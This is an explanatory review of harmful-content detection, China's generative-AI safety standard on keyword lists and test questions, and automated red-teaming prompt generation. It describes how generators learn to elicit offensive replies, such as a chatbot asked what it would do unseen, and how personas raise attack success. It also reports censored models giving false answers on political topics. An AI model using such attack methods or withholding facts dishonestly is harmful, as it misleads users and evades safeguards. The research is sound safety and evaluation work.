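Picking out the harmful words in a text assumes that particular words make it harmful. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, took 5,506 toxic texts, mostly insults and hate speech, and had people mark the words that made them toxic. In 33% of cases, the annotators marked the whole sentence. They agreed only moderately on which words to mark, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55, which can be read like Fleiss's kappa.

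Atil and colleagues also asked language models to mark the words. Two figures describe the results. Precision is the share of marked words that should have been marked, and recall is the share of toxic words that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o found most of the toxic words (recall 0.79), but nearly half of what it marked was not toxic (precision 0.55), giving it an F1 of 0.65. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more precise (0.66) but found less than half of the toxic words. A much smaller model trained for the task did best, with an F1 of 0.70. Newer models may well do better, but disagreement among people about which words are toxic limits how accurate any model can appear.

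Older techniques for locating toxic text find the words that most influenced a classifier's decision and treat those as the toxic ones. *ToxiTrace* (2026) found that language models located toxic passages in Chinese text substantially better than these techniques did.

**Some words are harmful in only one setting.** Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) studied a slang word for heroin that also means to hit something, in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. The word appeared in 5,895 posts in a sample from Twitter in September 2022, but only 28 of those were about opioids. A keyword list that included the word would flag all 5,895 posts, and a list without it would miss the 28. GPT-5, which read each post in full, flagged 30 and was right about 25. A human annotator had been unsure about the other five.

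Carpenter and colleagues compared six word lists with four language models on 4,062 posts, without singling out any particular word. The models found between 69% and 97% of the posts about opioids, and the lists found between 5% and 39%. But four of the six lists had higher precision than any of the models. A list of unambiguous terms can therefore be a good way to find some clear examples, but not to show that a dataset contains no others.

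**Spelling variants.** People can disguise a word by changing how it is written, for example by replacing Chinese characters with look-alikes. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on harmful and harmless Chinese text before and after such changes. The share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts they flagged rose by 4.7 points. Changing the key words worsened the models' performance more than changing the words around them. Human readers could identify 99% of the altered characters without context.

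This suggests that the models rely heavily on the key words, as a list does, although a list would completely miss any spelling it doesn't contain. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) found that traditional characters confused models less than sound-alikes, look-alikes or emoji did.

**Slang and coded language.** Some groups invent words, or give old ones new meanings, partly to keep outsiders from understanding. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) took 3,050 candidate words from each of two extremist forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist, and had experts decide which belonged to the group's own language. The best of the seven language models they tested, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 of 0.80 for the misogynist forum and 0.64 for the white supremacist one.

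Much of that difference comes from how the words are built. Members of the misogynist forum coin many words from the same few parts, which makes new ones easy to spot. When the researchers left out words with the most common parts, the best F1 for that forum fell to 0.71. A model's success with one group's slang is therefore a poor guide to its success with another's.

### Keeping a list up to date

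A keyword library goes out of date as people invent new terms. Direct tests of how well language models can update a list of harmful words are hard to find, but several experiments test parts of this task.

Updating a list partly involves noticing that an unfamiliar word has a harmful meaning. Carpenter and colleagues simulated new slang by replacing the ambiguous words in 160 posts, half of them about opioids, with the names of Pokémon characters. Four language models still found 59% of the opioid posts on average, and 98% of the posts they flagged were about opioids. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration found 10%. Missing two posts in five would be a serious fault in a filter, but it matters less when updating a list, because a few examples may be enough for a researcher to notice a new term and add it.

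People who make these lists also have to work out what new words mean. When de Kock and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 a word from the misogynist forum and only a general explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3% were correct. For the white supremacist forum, ten posts brought the figure to 73.5%, possibly because its members use more acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context. A tester who asks a model to list a group's slang from memory will probably get a poorer list than one who supplies recent posts.

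Examples can also cause errors. When the models had to decide whether a word belonged to the group's language at all, adding posts helped them find more of the words that did but also led them to accept more that didn't. The instructions said that the posts came from an extremist forum, which may have made ordinary words look suspicious.

The remaining step is finding candidate words in a large amount of text. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (2026) describes a system that searched 527 million Reddit posts for new words of any kind, using fixed rules and then several language models. It produced 1,021 candidates, of which 599 (58.7%) were real new words. A person could check a list that long in a few days, but would still have to decide which of the new words were harmful, and in what settings.

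## What does China's national standard require of keyword lists and test questions?

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China may have to give the government its list of blocked keywords and its safety test questions. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets minimum sizes, coverage and update schedules for both. The State Administration for Market Regulation (2025) and China's standards body issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

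The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated TC260-003 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The English titles vary between "safety" and "security" because the Chinese word *ānquán* means both.

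Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two kinds of unreliable output in sensitive services, such as medical information

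### How binding are the numbers?

GB/T marks a recommended national standard, while mandatory ones use GB alone. The sizes are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET's translation uses "shall" for some of the sizes, but the Chinese text has no equivalent word before the numbers and calls them "key points".

TC260-003 gave the sizes for keyword lists and test question sets in its main text, mostly as "should" provisions. A provider that missed a "should" provision could still conclude that it met the requirements in full, so under the document's wording, having 6,000 keywords instead of 10,000 would not have changed the overall result.

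The numbers matter more in practice because of a separate, binding rule, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It prohibits providers from generating several kinds of content, and the standard's first two groups of risks closely follow its wording. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a safety assessment and go through a procedure called filing. According to its introduction, the standard is partly meant to support filing.

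An undated Guangzhou municipal government guide describes how companies file and register models. To file, a company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model and submits the results, along with documents that include its blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with its extra content screening switched on and some without. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model, and then the national regulator does its own review. If a company's product calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company goes through a lighter procedure, registration, which doesn't require the safety assessment report.

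By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 completed registration.

Regulators may ask for far more than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the process and predate the current standard. If they are right, the main set was at least ten times the published minimum.

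### What the minimums guarantee

The standard describes one keyword library and three test question banks, the term Chinese standards use for maintained sets of safety test prompts. The main bank tests whether the model's output is safe. The second tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse, and the third tests whether it answers questions it should answer.

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum per category | Sum of category minimums | Update at least |
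|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each of 8 risks, 100 for each of 9 | 2,500 | Weekly |
| Main question bank | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risks, 20 for each of 14 | 1,130 | Monthly |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 17 risks | 340 | Monthly |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 260 | Monthly |

The category minimums for keywords add up to 2,500 (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the provider can put the other 7,500 in any category. A library with 100 terms for age discrimination and 7,700 for subversion would meet every minimum. The minimums for the main question bank add up to 1,130 (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), which leaves 870 questions for the provider to place in any category. Two banks that both follow the standard could therefore give the same model quite different scores.

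The keyword library has to cover only the values and discrimination risks. Providers don't need to include keywords for privacy or trade secrets, perhaps because few words reliably indicate either.

The 2025 standard has no separate category for fraud, malware or weapons. TC260-003 urged providers to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard does not. These subjects could come under "other content prohibited by laws", but a question bank that omits them could still meet every minimum.

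The standard also has no rule about how different entries must be. Spelling variants of one term could presumably count as separate keywords, and rewordings of one question as separate questions. A library of 10,000 keywords might contain only 2,000 terms, each spelled five ways. That could make a better filter than 10,000 unrelated terms, because people can easily get around a keyword list by changing the spelling, but the total doesn't show which kind of library a provider has.

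The 2025 version added that the questions must cover every language and type of output the service supports, but it set no minimum number for each. A Chinese chatbot that also works in French could apparently cover French with one question.

### What the keywords are for

Providers must filter all their training data before using it, and the standard lists keywords as one way to do this. They must also screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means, and act against people who repeatedly enter prohibited material, for example by suspending their access. TC260-003 set the limit at three prohibited entries in a row or five in a day, while the new standard lets the provider set the limit. Models that run on a user's own device need a keyword library or something similar to check their replies.

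The appendix describes two checks on the filtered training data. People read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A program then checks at least 10% of the data with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98% must pass.

The second check can be circular, because the standard does not forbid a provider from filtering its data with a keyword list and then checking the result with the same list. The data will then score close to 100% no matter what the list misses, so people's reading of a sample is much better evidence.

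### Passing the test

At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks, which amounts to a maximum attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. This requirement is in the main text, and the method for measuring it is in the appendix. People judge the replies to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the main bank, and a program, again using keywords or classifiers, judges the replies to at least 1,000.

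The 90% threshold applies to the model's own output, before any other processing, so a provider can't reach it by filtering replies for keywords. This may be why regulators want test accounts without the extra screening.

An overall pass rate can hide complete failure in some categories. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 for each of the seven types of violation of other people's rights, which include invading privacy, damaging reputations and endangering users' health. A model that fails all 140 of those questions and passes everything else would score 93%, which is still a pass.

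The refusal tests might not catch this, because the questions the model should refuse only have to cover the values and discrimination risks. For these tests, people check at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. On 300 questions, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but the standard doesn't mention one.

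The second limit stops a model from passing by refusing everything. It allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that gives the 5% limit but omits that it applies only to those questions. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and officially honoured martyrs, so a provider can't block every political subject. Together, the two limits probably favour models that give acceptable answers about politics over models that avoid it.

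### Do the numbers call for a language model?

People could write enough questions by hand to meet the published minimums. The three question banks total 3,000 questions if none overlap, and ten people each writing 30 a day would finish in ten working days. The same team would need 233 working days, or most of a year, to write the 70,000 questions in the *Wall Street Journal* report, so using a language model to generate them would be very attractive.

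A provider has to update its keywords every week and its questions every month, which is another reason to automate the work. But the standard doesn't specify how much must change, so adding one keyword a week might be enough.

Neither the standard nor the Guangzhou guide requires a company to disclose who or what wrote its questions, so it's unclear how many providers use a language model. Some companies pay agencies to help them prepare for the test, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises another *Wall Street Journal* report. The summary doesn't mention how the agencies produce their practice questions.

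The documented cases of automation come from research. *S-Eval* (2024) describes a system that automatically generates safety tests from a four-level harm taxonomy, which its developers based partly on different countries' policies. When a new risk appears, they can update the taxonomy and generate new test cases. This would suit a monthly deadline, but it isn't evidence that any company has used the system for filing.

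Researchers have also built tests from the official list of risks. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) covers the 31 categories in TC260-003 with multiple-choice and open questions, some of which include earlier conversation, and tested ten Chinese models. Outsiders can use a public test like this to compare models on the government's categories, which they can't do with the question banks that companies submit privately.

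### Safety or censorship?

At least three of the 31 risks concern political speech: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining national unity. The Chinese government treats these as safety risks alongside terrorism and ethnic hatred. The aims of the Interim Measures include national security and the public interest.

Critics call much of this censorship. CSET wrote in its introduction to a May 2024 draft of the standard that the main aim was to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which it said included pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The China Media Project argues that filing mainly tests whether a model is likely to violate the Party's values. When its researchers asked chatbots about a bullying incident that had led to protests, some answers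 were cut short.

Most of the 31 risks in the standard, such as discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. But a rule against harming the national image can cover accurate criticism, unlike a rule against fraud or violence.

The minimums are a poor guide to how political the tests are. Only 600 of the 10,000 keywords (6%) must cover the three risks above, but a provider could raise that to 8,100 (81%) by putting all its unallocated keywords there. Only 60 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse (12%) must cover these risks. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, about half of the refusal questions that companies submitted concerned political ideology and criticism, so the actual tests may be much more political than the minimums require.

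### Using the same method to find censorship

Researchers outside China have used a language model to write questions for the opposite purpose, to find out what information is censored in Chinese models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 politically sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers for accuracy.

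The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average accuracy, including two to ten from each topic. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. To get reference answers, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, split its answers into separate facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Gemini then judged which of these facts a model's answer stated, omitted or contradicted, and gave the answer an honesty score from 0 to 100.

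Three larger Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored below 30. These scores don't measure how often the models censor these topics in general, because the test contains roughly the tenth of the questions that one Chinese model did worst on, and related models probably do badly on the same ones. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers to ones that Qwen always refused, since they wanted to study how models withhold information. Scores on the original 960 questions would better indicate the general rate of censorship.

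American models wrote the questions, supplied the facts and judged the answers, so any mistakes or biases they share could go unnoticed. Still, the Chinese models sometimes gave the correct facts themselves, which is good evidence that many of their false answers aren't caused by a lack of information.

In a *PNAS Nexus* study reported by Euronews (2026), researchers asked Chinese and foreign models the same set of more than 100 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to answer inaccurately. The study doesn't show how much of this difference comes from filing, since models also learn from the Chinese internet.

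American models have related problems. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. It also reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found them more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise governments of countries that restrict political speech as requests to criticise other governments.

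## How varied are the prompts a model writes?

China's standard sets a minimum of 2,000 questions, but a set that size may contain far fewer distinct tests. Language models repeat themselves when writing prompts, as practitioners often complain, and the repetition can be hard to see because prompts vary in several ways.

Fraud prompts can differ in topic, wording, intent and imagined user. Topics might include investment scams and bank impersonation. Wording differs when two prompts ask for the same fake message in different sentences. Intent differs when one person wants the message in order to steal and another wants it to train bank staff. The imagined user might be a bored teenager or a professional criminal. A set of prompts can vary a lot in one of these ways and not at all in another, as when it contains a hundred rewordings of one request, or a hundred scams each requested in the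 same sentence. Researchers usually report a single diversity score, which mostly reflects wording or topic.

### Two common measures

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. It uses BLEU, a score originally designed for machine translation, which counts how many of a text's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference text. As *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains, Self-BLEU scores every text in a set against all the others and takes the average. A lower figure means more variety. For two texts of equal length, the usual version is:

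BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in one text that also appear in the other, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on.

The questions "How do I repair a flat tyre?" and "How do I repair a dripping tap?" share five of their seven words, and the pair's full score is 0.61. If the second question is instead "What's the best fix for a puncture?", only one word in seven matches and no sequence of two or more words does, so the score drops to zero. By this measure the second pair is far more varied, even though both of its questions ask how to repair a flat tyre.

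The other common measure is average embedding similarity, the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Researchers often report one minus this figure as the diversity. The two tyre questions should have similar embeddings, but the average can still be misleading. For example, a set of ten questions might contain five copies of the tyre question and five copies of a question about birthday cakes. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have a similarity of 1. If the other 25 have a similarity of 0, the average is 20 ÷ 45, or 0.44. A set of ten different questions in which every pair has a similarity of 0.44 gets the same score, even though it contains five times as many distinct requests.

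Embeddings are probably also poor at telling different intents or users apart. A landlord and a tenant who ask how to end a tenancy early use nearly the same words, but they need different answers.

Prompt length also affects measured variety. Tava (2026) measured the average distance (one minus the similarity) between prompts that a model wrote for the same harmful request in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. It was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. A generator that starts writing longer prompts can therefore seem to lose variety even if its ideas are as varied as before.

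Measures of variety agree only moderately. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares scores based on word sequences, embeddings and a language model's judgment for sets of ten creative responses, and finds correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 between them. The word-sequence score was already near its maximum for sets the language model rated 2 or 3 out of 5, so it barely distinguished moderately varied sets from very varied ones. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found low agreement between measures of wording and measures of meaning. It advises against judging diversity without quality, since a generator could otherwise raise its score by writing nonsense.

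A tester can check a diversity measure by trying it on texts whose diversity is already known. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes how researchers build such sets, for example by controlling how many of the texts are paraphrases. If a tester replaces half of a dataset with paraphrases of the other half and the score hardly changes, the score doesn't track the number of distinct requests.

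### The experiment that showed the trade-off

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, compared four ways of generating test prompts and found that the most successful one also produced very repetitive prompts. The target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's large language model Gopher, which also wrote the questions. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, classified each reply as offensive or not.

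In the simplest method, called zero-shot generation, the researchers gave Gopher a heading for a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions this way. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

The other three methods built on these results:

- In few-shot generation, the researchers put five of the zero-shot questions into each request as examples. They picked questions at random but strongly favoured those that had drawn offensive replies.
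- In supervised learning, they trained the generator further on the questions that had worked. They stopped after one pass through the data to limit the loss of variety.
- In reinforcement learning, the generator wrote questions, the judge scored the replies, and a training program made high-scoring questions more likely.

Few-shot generation drew more offensive replies than zero-shot generation and was about as varied. Supervised learning had a similar success rate to few-shot generation but produced less varied questions. Reinforcement learning drew the most offensive replies. In its most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the generator learned to ask about that repeatedly.

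A more cautious setting produced questions about as varied and successful as those the crowdworkers wrote. None of the zero-shot, few-shot, reinforcement learning or human sets was both the most varied and the most successful.

The model and the crowdworkers also found different problems. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases in the generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of them never appeared in what the crowdworkers wrote. The crowdworkers were much more openly hostile, with 36% of their questions offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. Self-BLEU would not capture these differences, because it only compares questions within the same set.

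Changing the heading let the researchers move to a new topic, usually within minutes. They generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some were real helpline numbers given in the wrong context, and at least one was a private mobile number. They also searched the replies to the original 500,000 questions for text copied from the training data and found 1,709 cases.

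In one test for bias, researchers used a model to list 10,000 groups of people, then put each group into the same set of questions. The list included groups a human tester might not have thought of, but also some that seem less worth testing, such as gnomes and people who like brunch.

The 3.7% and 40% describe a chatbot from 2022, whose weaknesses differ from those of current models, but the trade-off between success and variety has persisted. Tava trained three copies of a more recent open model to write prompts, rewarding them only for success, while also training the target model to resist. The requests came from AdvBench, a public list that contains many near-duplicates. The share of requests on which the generator's first attempt worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average distance between its prompts for the same request fell by 37% to 39%.

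Some of that fall occurred because the prompts in two of the runs roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the fall was 28% to 32%. Other signs also suggest that the prompts really did become more repetitive. The share of near-duplicates rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%, and one way of framing requests accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end.

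Variety fell substantially in all three runs, though in two of them it first rose, by as much as 66%. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that the diversity scores had dropped, so the final figures are somewhat less certain than they look.

### Why rewarding success reduces variety

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a pass-or-fail reward does not favor a generator that writes many different successful prompts over one that repeats a single successful prompt. If each prompt that works gets a reward of 1 and each one that doesn't gets 0, both generators have a perfect average.

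That explains why training doesn't protect variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it actively reduces it. Let p be the probability that the generator writes a certain kind of prompt, and let a be its advantage, meaning how much better than average its reward is. In a simplified model of training, for two kinds of prompt A and B:

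rate of change of log(p_A ÷ p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

Suppose 6% of the generator's prompts are about investment scams, 4% are about fake charities, both kinds always work, and everything else fails. The average reward is then 0.10, and each kind has an advantage of 0.90. The training signal is 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054 for investment scams and 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036 for fake charities. The share of investment scams grows faster, although they work no better, because the generator writes about them more often and so gets rewarded for them more often. As their share grows, so does their training signal. The process slows once nearly every prompt works, because then no kind is much better than average, but by then one kind may make up most of the prompts.

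The usual protection is a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If q(y) is the trained generator's probability of writing prompt y, and b(y) is the original model's probability, then:

KL = sum over all prompts of q(y) × log(q(y) ÷ b(y))

Training then maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A generator that writes one question over and over differs greatly from the original model, so its penalty is large.

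In theory, this works very well. The best possible generator under the penalty writes each prompt with a probability proportional to b(y) × e^(reward ÷ β). With a pass-or-fail reward, every successful prompt gets the same boost, so successful prompts keep their original proportions to one another. Take β = 0.2, which gives a boost of e⁵, or about 148. If 3.7% of the original model's questions worked, as in the zero-shot experiment, then about 85% of the new generator's questions would work:

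(0.037 × 148) ÷ (0.037 × 148 + 0.963) = 0.85

And they would be as varied as the 3.7% had been.

Real generators can't match this ideal exactly, so training selects an approximation. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which count as successes. One imperfect generator succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its successes almost exactly as the ideal one does. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. When the penalty is weak, training favors the second because the extra five percentage points of success outweigh the lost variety.

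Keeping the original proportions can also be a problem. If 95% of the original model's successful prompts were about one kind of scam, 95% of the ideal generator's prompts would be too. This may partly explain why *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that under common settings, including a weak penalty and equal rewards, the training target is concentrated in one area.

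A stronger penalty can make the model less successful at its task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but reduced accuracy on the training tasks. Likewise, in the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the 40% success rate came from the weakest of the three penalties they tried. Developers of much larger systems face this problem too. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, whose goals include writing diverse attacks even for a single objective.

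### What repetition costs

The more alike a target model's responses to similar prompts are, the more repetition reduces the precision of the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a dataset has n prompts in groups of m similar ones. Each prompt has a probability p of drawing a harmful response, so the variance of a single outcome is v = p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group. If r = 1, the two outcomes are always the same, and if r = 0, knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

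The variance of the total number of harmful responses is the sum of the n individual variances plus the covariances within groups. Each prompt has m − 1 partners, and each pairing adds r × v, so:

variance of the total = n × v + n × (m − 1) × r × v

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the ASR:

variance of the ASR = (v ÷ n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent prompts, this would be v ÷ n. The dataset is therefore as precise as a smaller set of independent prompts, whose size is:

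effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

The table applies this to the earlier example of 2,000 prompts in groups of ten, with a measured ASR of 7.5%.

| Correlation within groups (r) | Effective sample size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 6.3% to 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,053 | 5.9% to 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 541 | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.8% to 11.2% |

Even a weak correlation is expensive. At r = 0.1, the groups look almost unrelated, but nearly half of the sample is gone.

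Adding more rewordings doesn't help much either. With 200 distinct requests and r = 0.3, ten wordings of each give an effective sample size of 541. A hundred wordings of each, or 20,000 prompts in all, raise it only to 651. The limit is the number of requests divided by r, which is 667 here. A tester with a fixed budget will usually get more precision from new requests than from more rewordings.

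A tester can estimate r from the results. If D is the share of same-group pairs in which one response is harmful and the other is safe, then:

r = 1 − D ÷ (2p(1 − p))

With an ASR of 7.5% and different outcomes in 5% of pairs, r is about 0.64 and the effective sample size is about 296. Because r depends on how the target model responds, the same dataset can be much more informative about one model than about another.

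Real groups are rarely the same size, so the average group size in the formula, m, has to give large groups more weight. It becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. Suppose 78% of 2,000 prompts share one theme, as in the reinforcement learning experiment, and the other 440 are unrelated. Then m is about 1,217, and with r at only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 16. A sample that small would make the percentage almost useless as an estimate of how the model handles harmful requests in general, but it hardly matters to a tester who only wants to find a weakness, since one successful theme is a real discovery.

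### Do the remedies work?

The simplest way to make the prompts more varied is to give the generator topics instead of letting it choose them. AART's lists do this by combining activities, regions and kinds of text. NodeSyn, the system with three-level taxonomies of medical advice and self-harm, also attaches real-world details to each topic. A language model searches for published sources on the topic and extracts details such as countries and affected social groups, which go into the request for prompts.

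Rashid and colleagues compared NodeSyn's prompts with prompts from a model that they had simply asked for creative questions. On average, the four target models failed on 29.8% of NodeSyn's medical prompts and 6.5% of those from the simple request. For self-harm, the figures were 16.5% and 5.1%. A version of NodeSyn with two taxonomy levels instead of three already reached 24.9% for medical prompts and 13.8% for self-harm, so most of the gain did not come from the third level.

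These are failure rates, and the main results include no measure of variety. The NodeSyn prompts may have succeeded because they were less explicit. One safety classifier rated 56% of them safe, compared with 14% of the human-written prompts. A grid of categories guarantees that every category gets some prompts, which is an advantage over an open request, but the prompts within a category can still repeat one another.

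Quality-diversity search is designed to find prompts that are both successful and varied. A program stores successful prompts in the cells of a grid, with, for example, categories of harm along one side and styles of request along the other. It then has a language model alter stored prompts and keeps the altered versions that do better. The program compares each prompt only with others in its own cell, so one very successful pattern shouldn't fill the whole collection.

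Measured diversity varies widely between studies. *OpenRT* (2026) tested many automated methods and gave Rainbow Teaming, the best-known system of this kind, a diversity score below 0.001 because it produced almost identical prompts for different requests. RainbowPlus, a later system based on it, scored 0.592 in a separate study. The studies used different set-ups, so the gap may reflect how the researchers ran the systems or measured diversity more than the systems themselves. The grid that such a system fills can also end up with prompts that have different labels but are otherwise nearly the same.

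Another remedy is to reward the generator for novelty as well as success, but it will then produce whatever the novelty score counts. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks hidden in the material that AI agents read, found that generators could satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies. Their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. *PIPETTE* instead keeps a list of strategies the generator has already used and rewards new ones only when the attack succeeds, so the generator can't earn the reward with broken text.

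Researchers can also change the training objective. One approach, the generative flow network, trains a generator to write prompts in proportion to their reward rather than only maximizing reward. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) found that the standard version still collapsed, with a Self-BLEU of 0.98. A modified version lowered that to 0.64, with an ASR of 92.55% and 134 distinct clusters of attacks. A rival method had an even lower Self-BLEU, but its ASR was only 7.36%. A cluster count is more useful to a tester than an average similarity score, although it depends on how alike two prompts must be to share a cluster. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often that outcome occurs, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. This worked on a simple grid with several equally good regions, where standard training settled on one, but their experiments don't include red teaming.

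### Giving the generator a character to play

Most of these remedies vary the topic or wording. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tried to vary the imagined user. It added personas to RainbowPlus, so that the language model altered each prompt as a particular person might. The personas included experts in red teaming, described by their profession and motives, and ordinary users, described by details such as age, family and religion. The researchers wrote four personas and had a language model generate others to suit each prompt.

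They started from up to 150 existing requests and tested six target models. The diversity score is one minus Self-BLEU, counting single words only.

| Method | Average ASR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without personas | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Fixed expert: political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| Fixed expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Fixed user: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
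| Fixed user: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Using a single persona lowered the diversity score in three of four cases, because every prompt shared parts of the same background, while using generated personas raised it. Expert personas increased the attack success rate more, and ordinary-user personas increased diversity more. Deng and colleagues think this is because motives make prompts more effective, while personal circumstances make them more varied.

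The evidence that personas add variety is weaker than it looks. Single-word overlap is a very crude measure, and each persona brings its own vocabulary. If one prompt mentions a yoga class and another a school run, they score as more varied even when both people want the same thing. The words that distinguished successful prompts from the stay-at-home mother included "mom", so some of the added variety was only in the wording. The researchers also computed embedding distances and found that the generated users' prompts moved furthest from the original requests. That is better evidence of a change in meaning, but it doesn't show that the prompts differ from one another, because they could all have moved in the same direction.

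Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can be stereotypical and are no substitute for people with real experience. They therefore built a version in which human testers write the personas, and tried it with 11 practitioners. All of them were surprised by some of the prompts their own personas led to, and said they would not have thought of those directions. Several held back when writing as themselves and went further when writing about an invented character. A person's choice of persona can therefore limit what gets tested, just as a taxonomy can.

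### When is another kind of prompt worth adding?

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between more kinds of prompt and more prompts of each kind. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied this choice for the data used to train activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Four language models wrote conversations to train probes for three tasks: recognising high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions.

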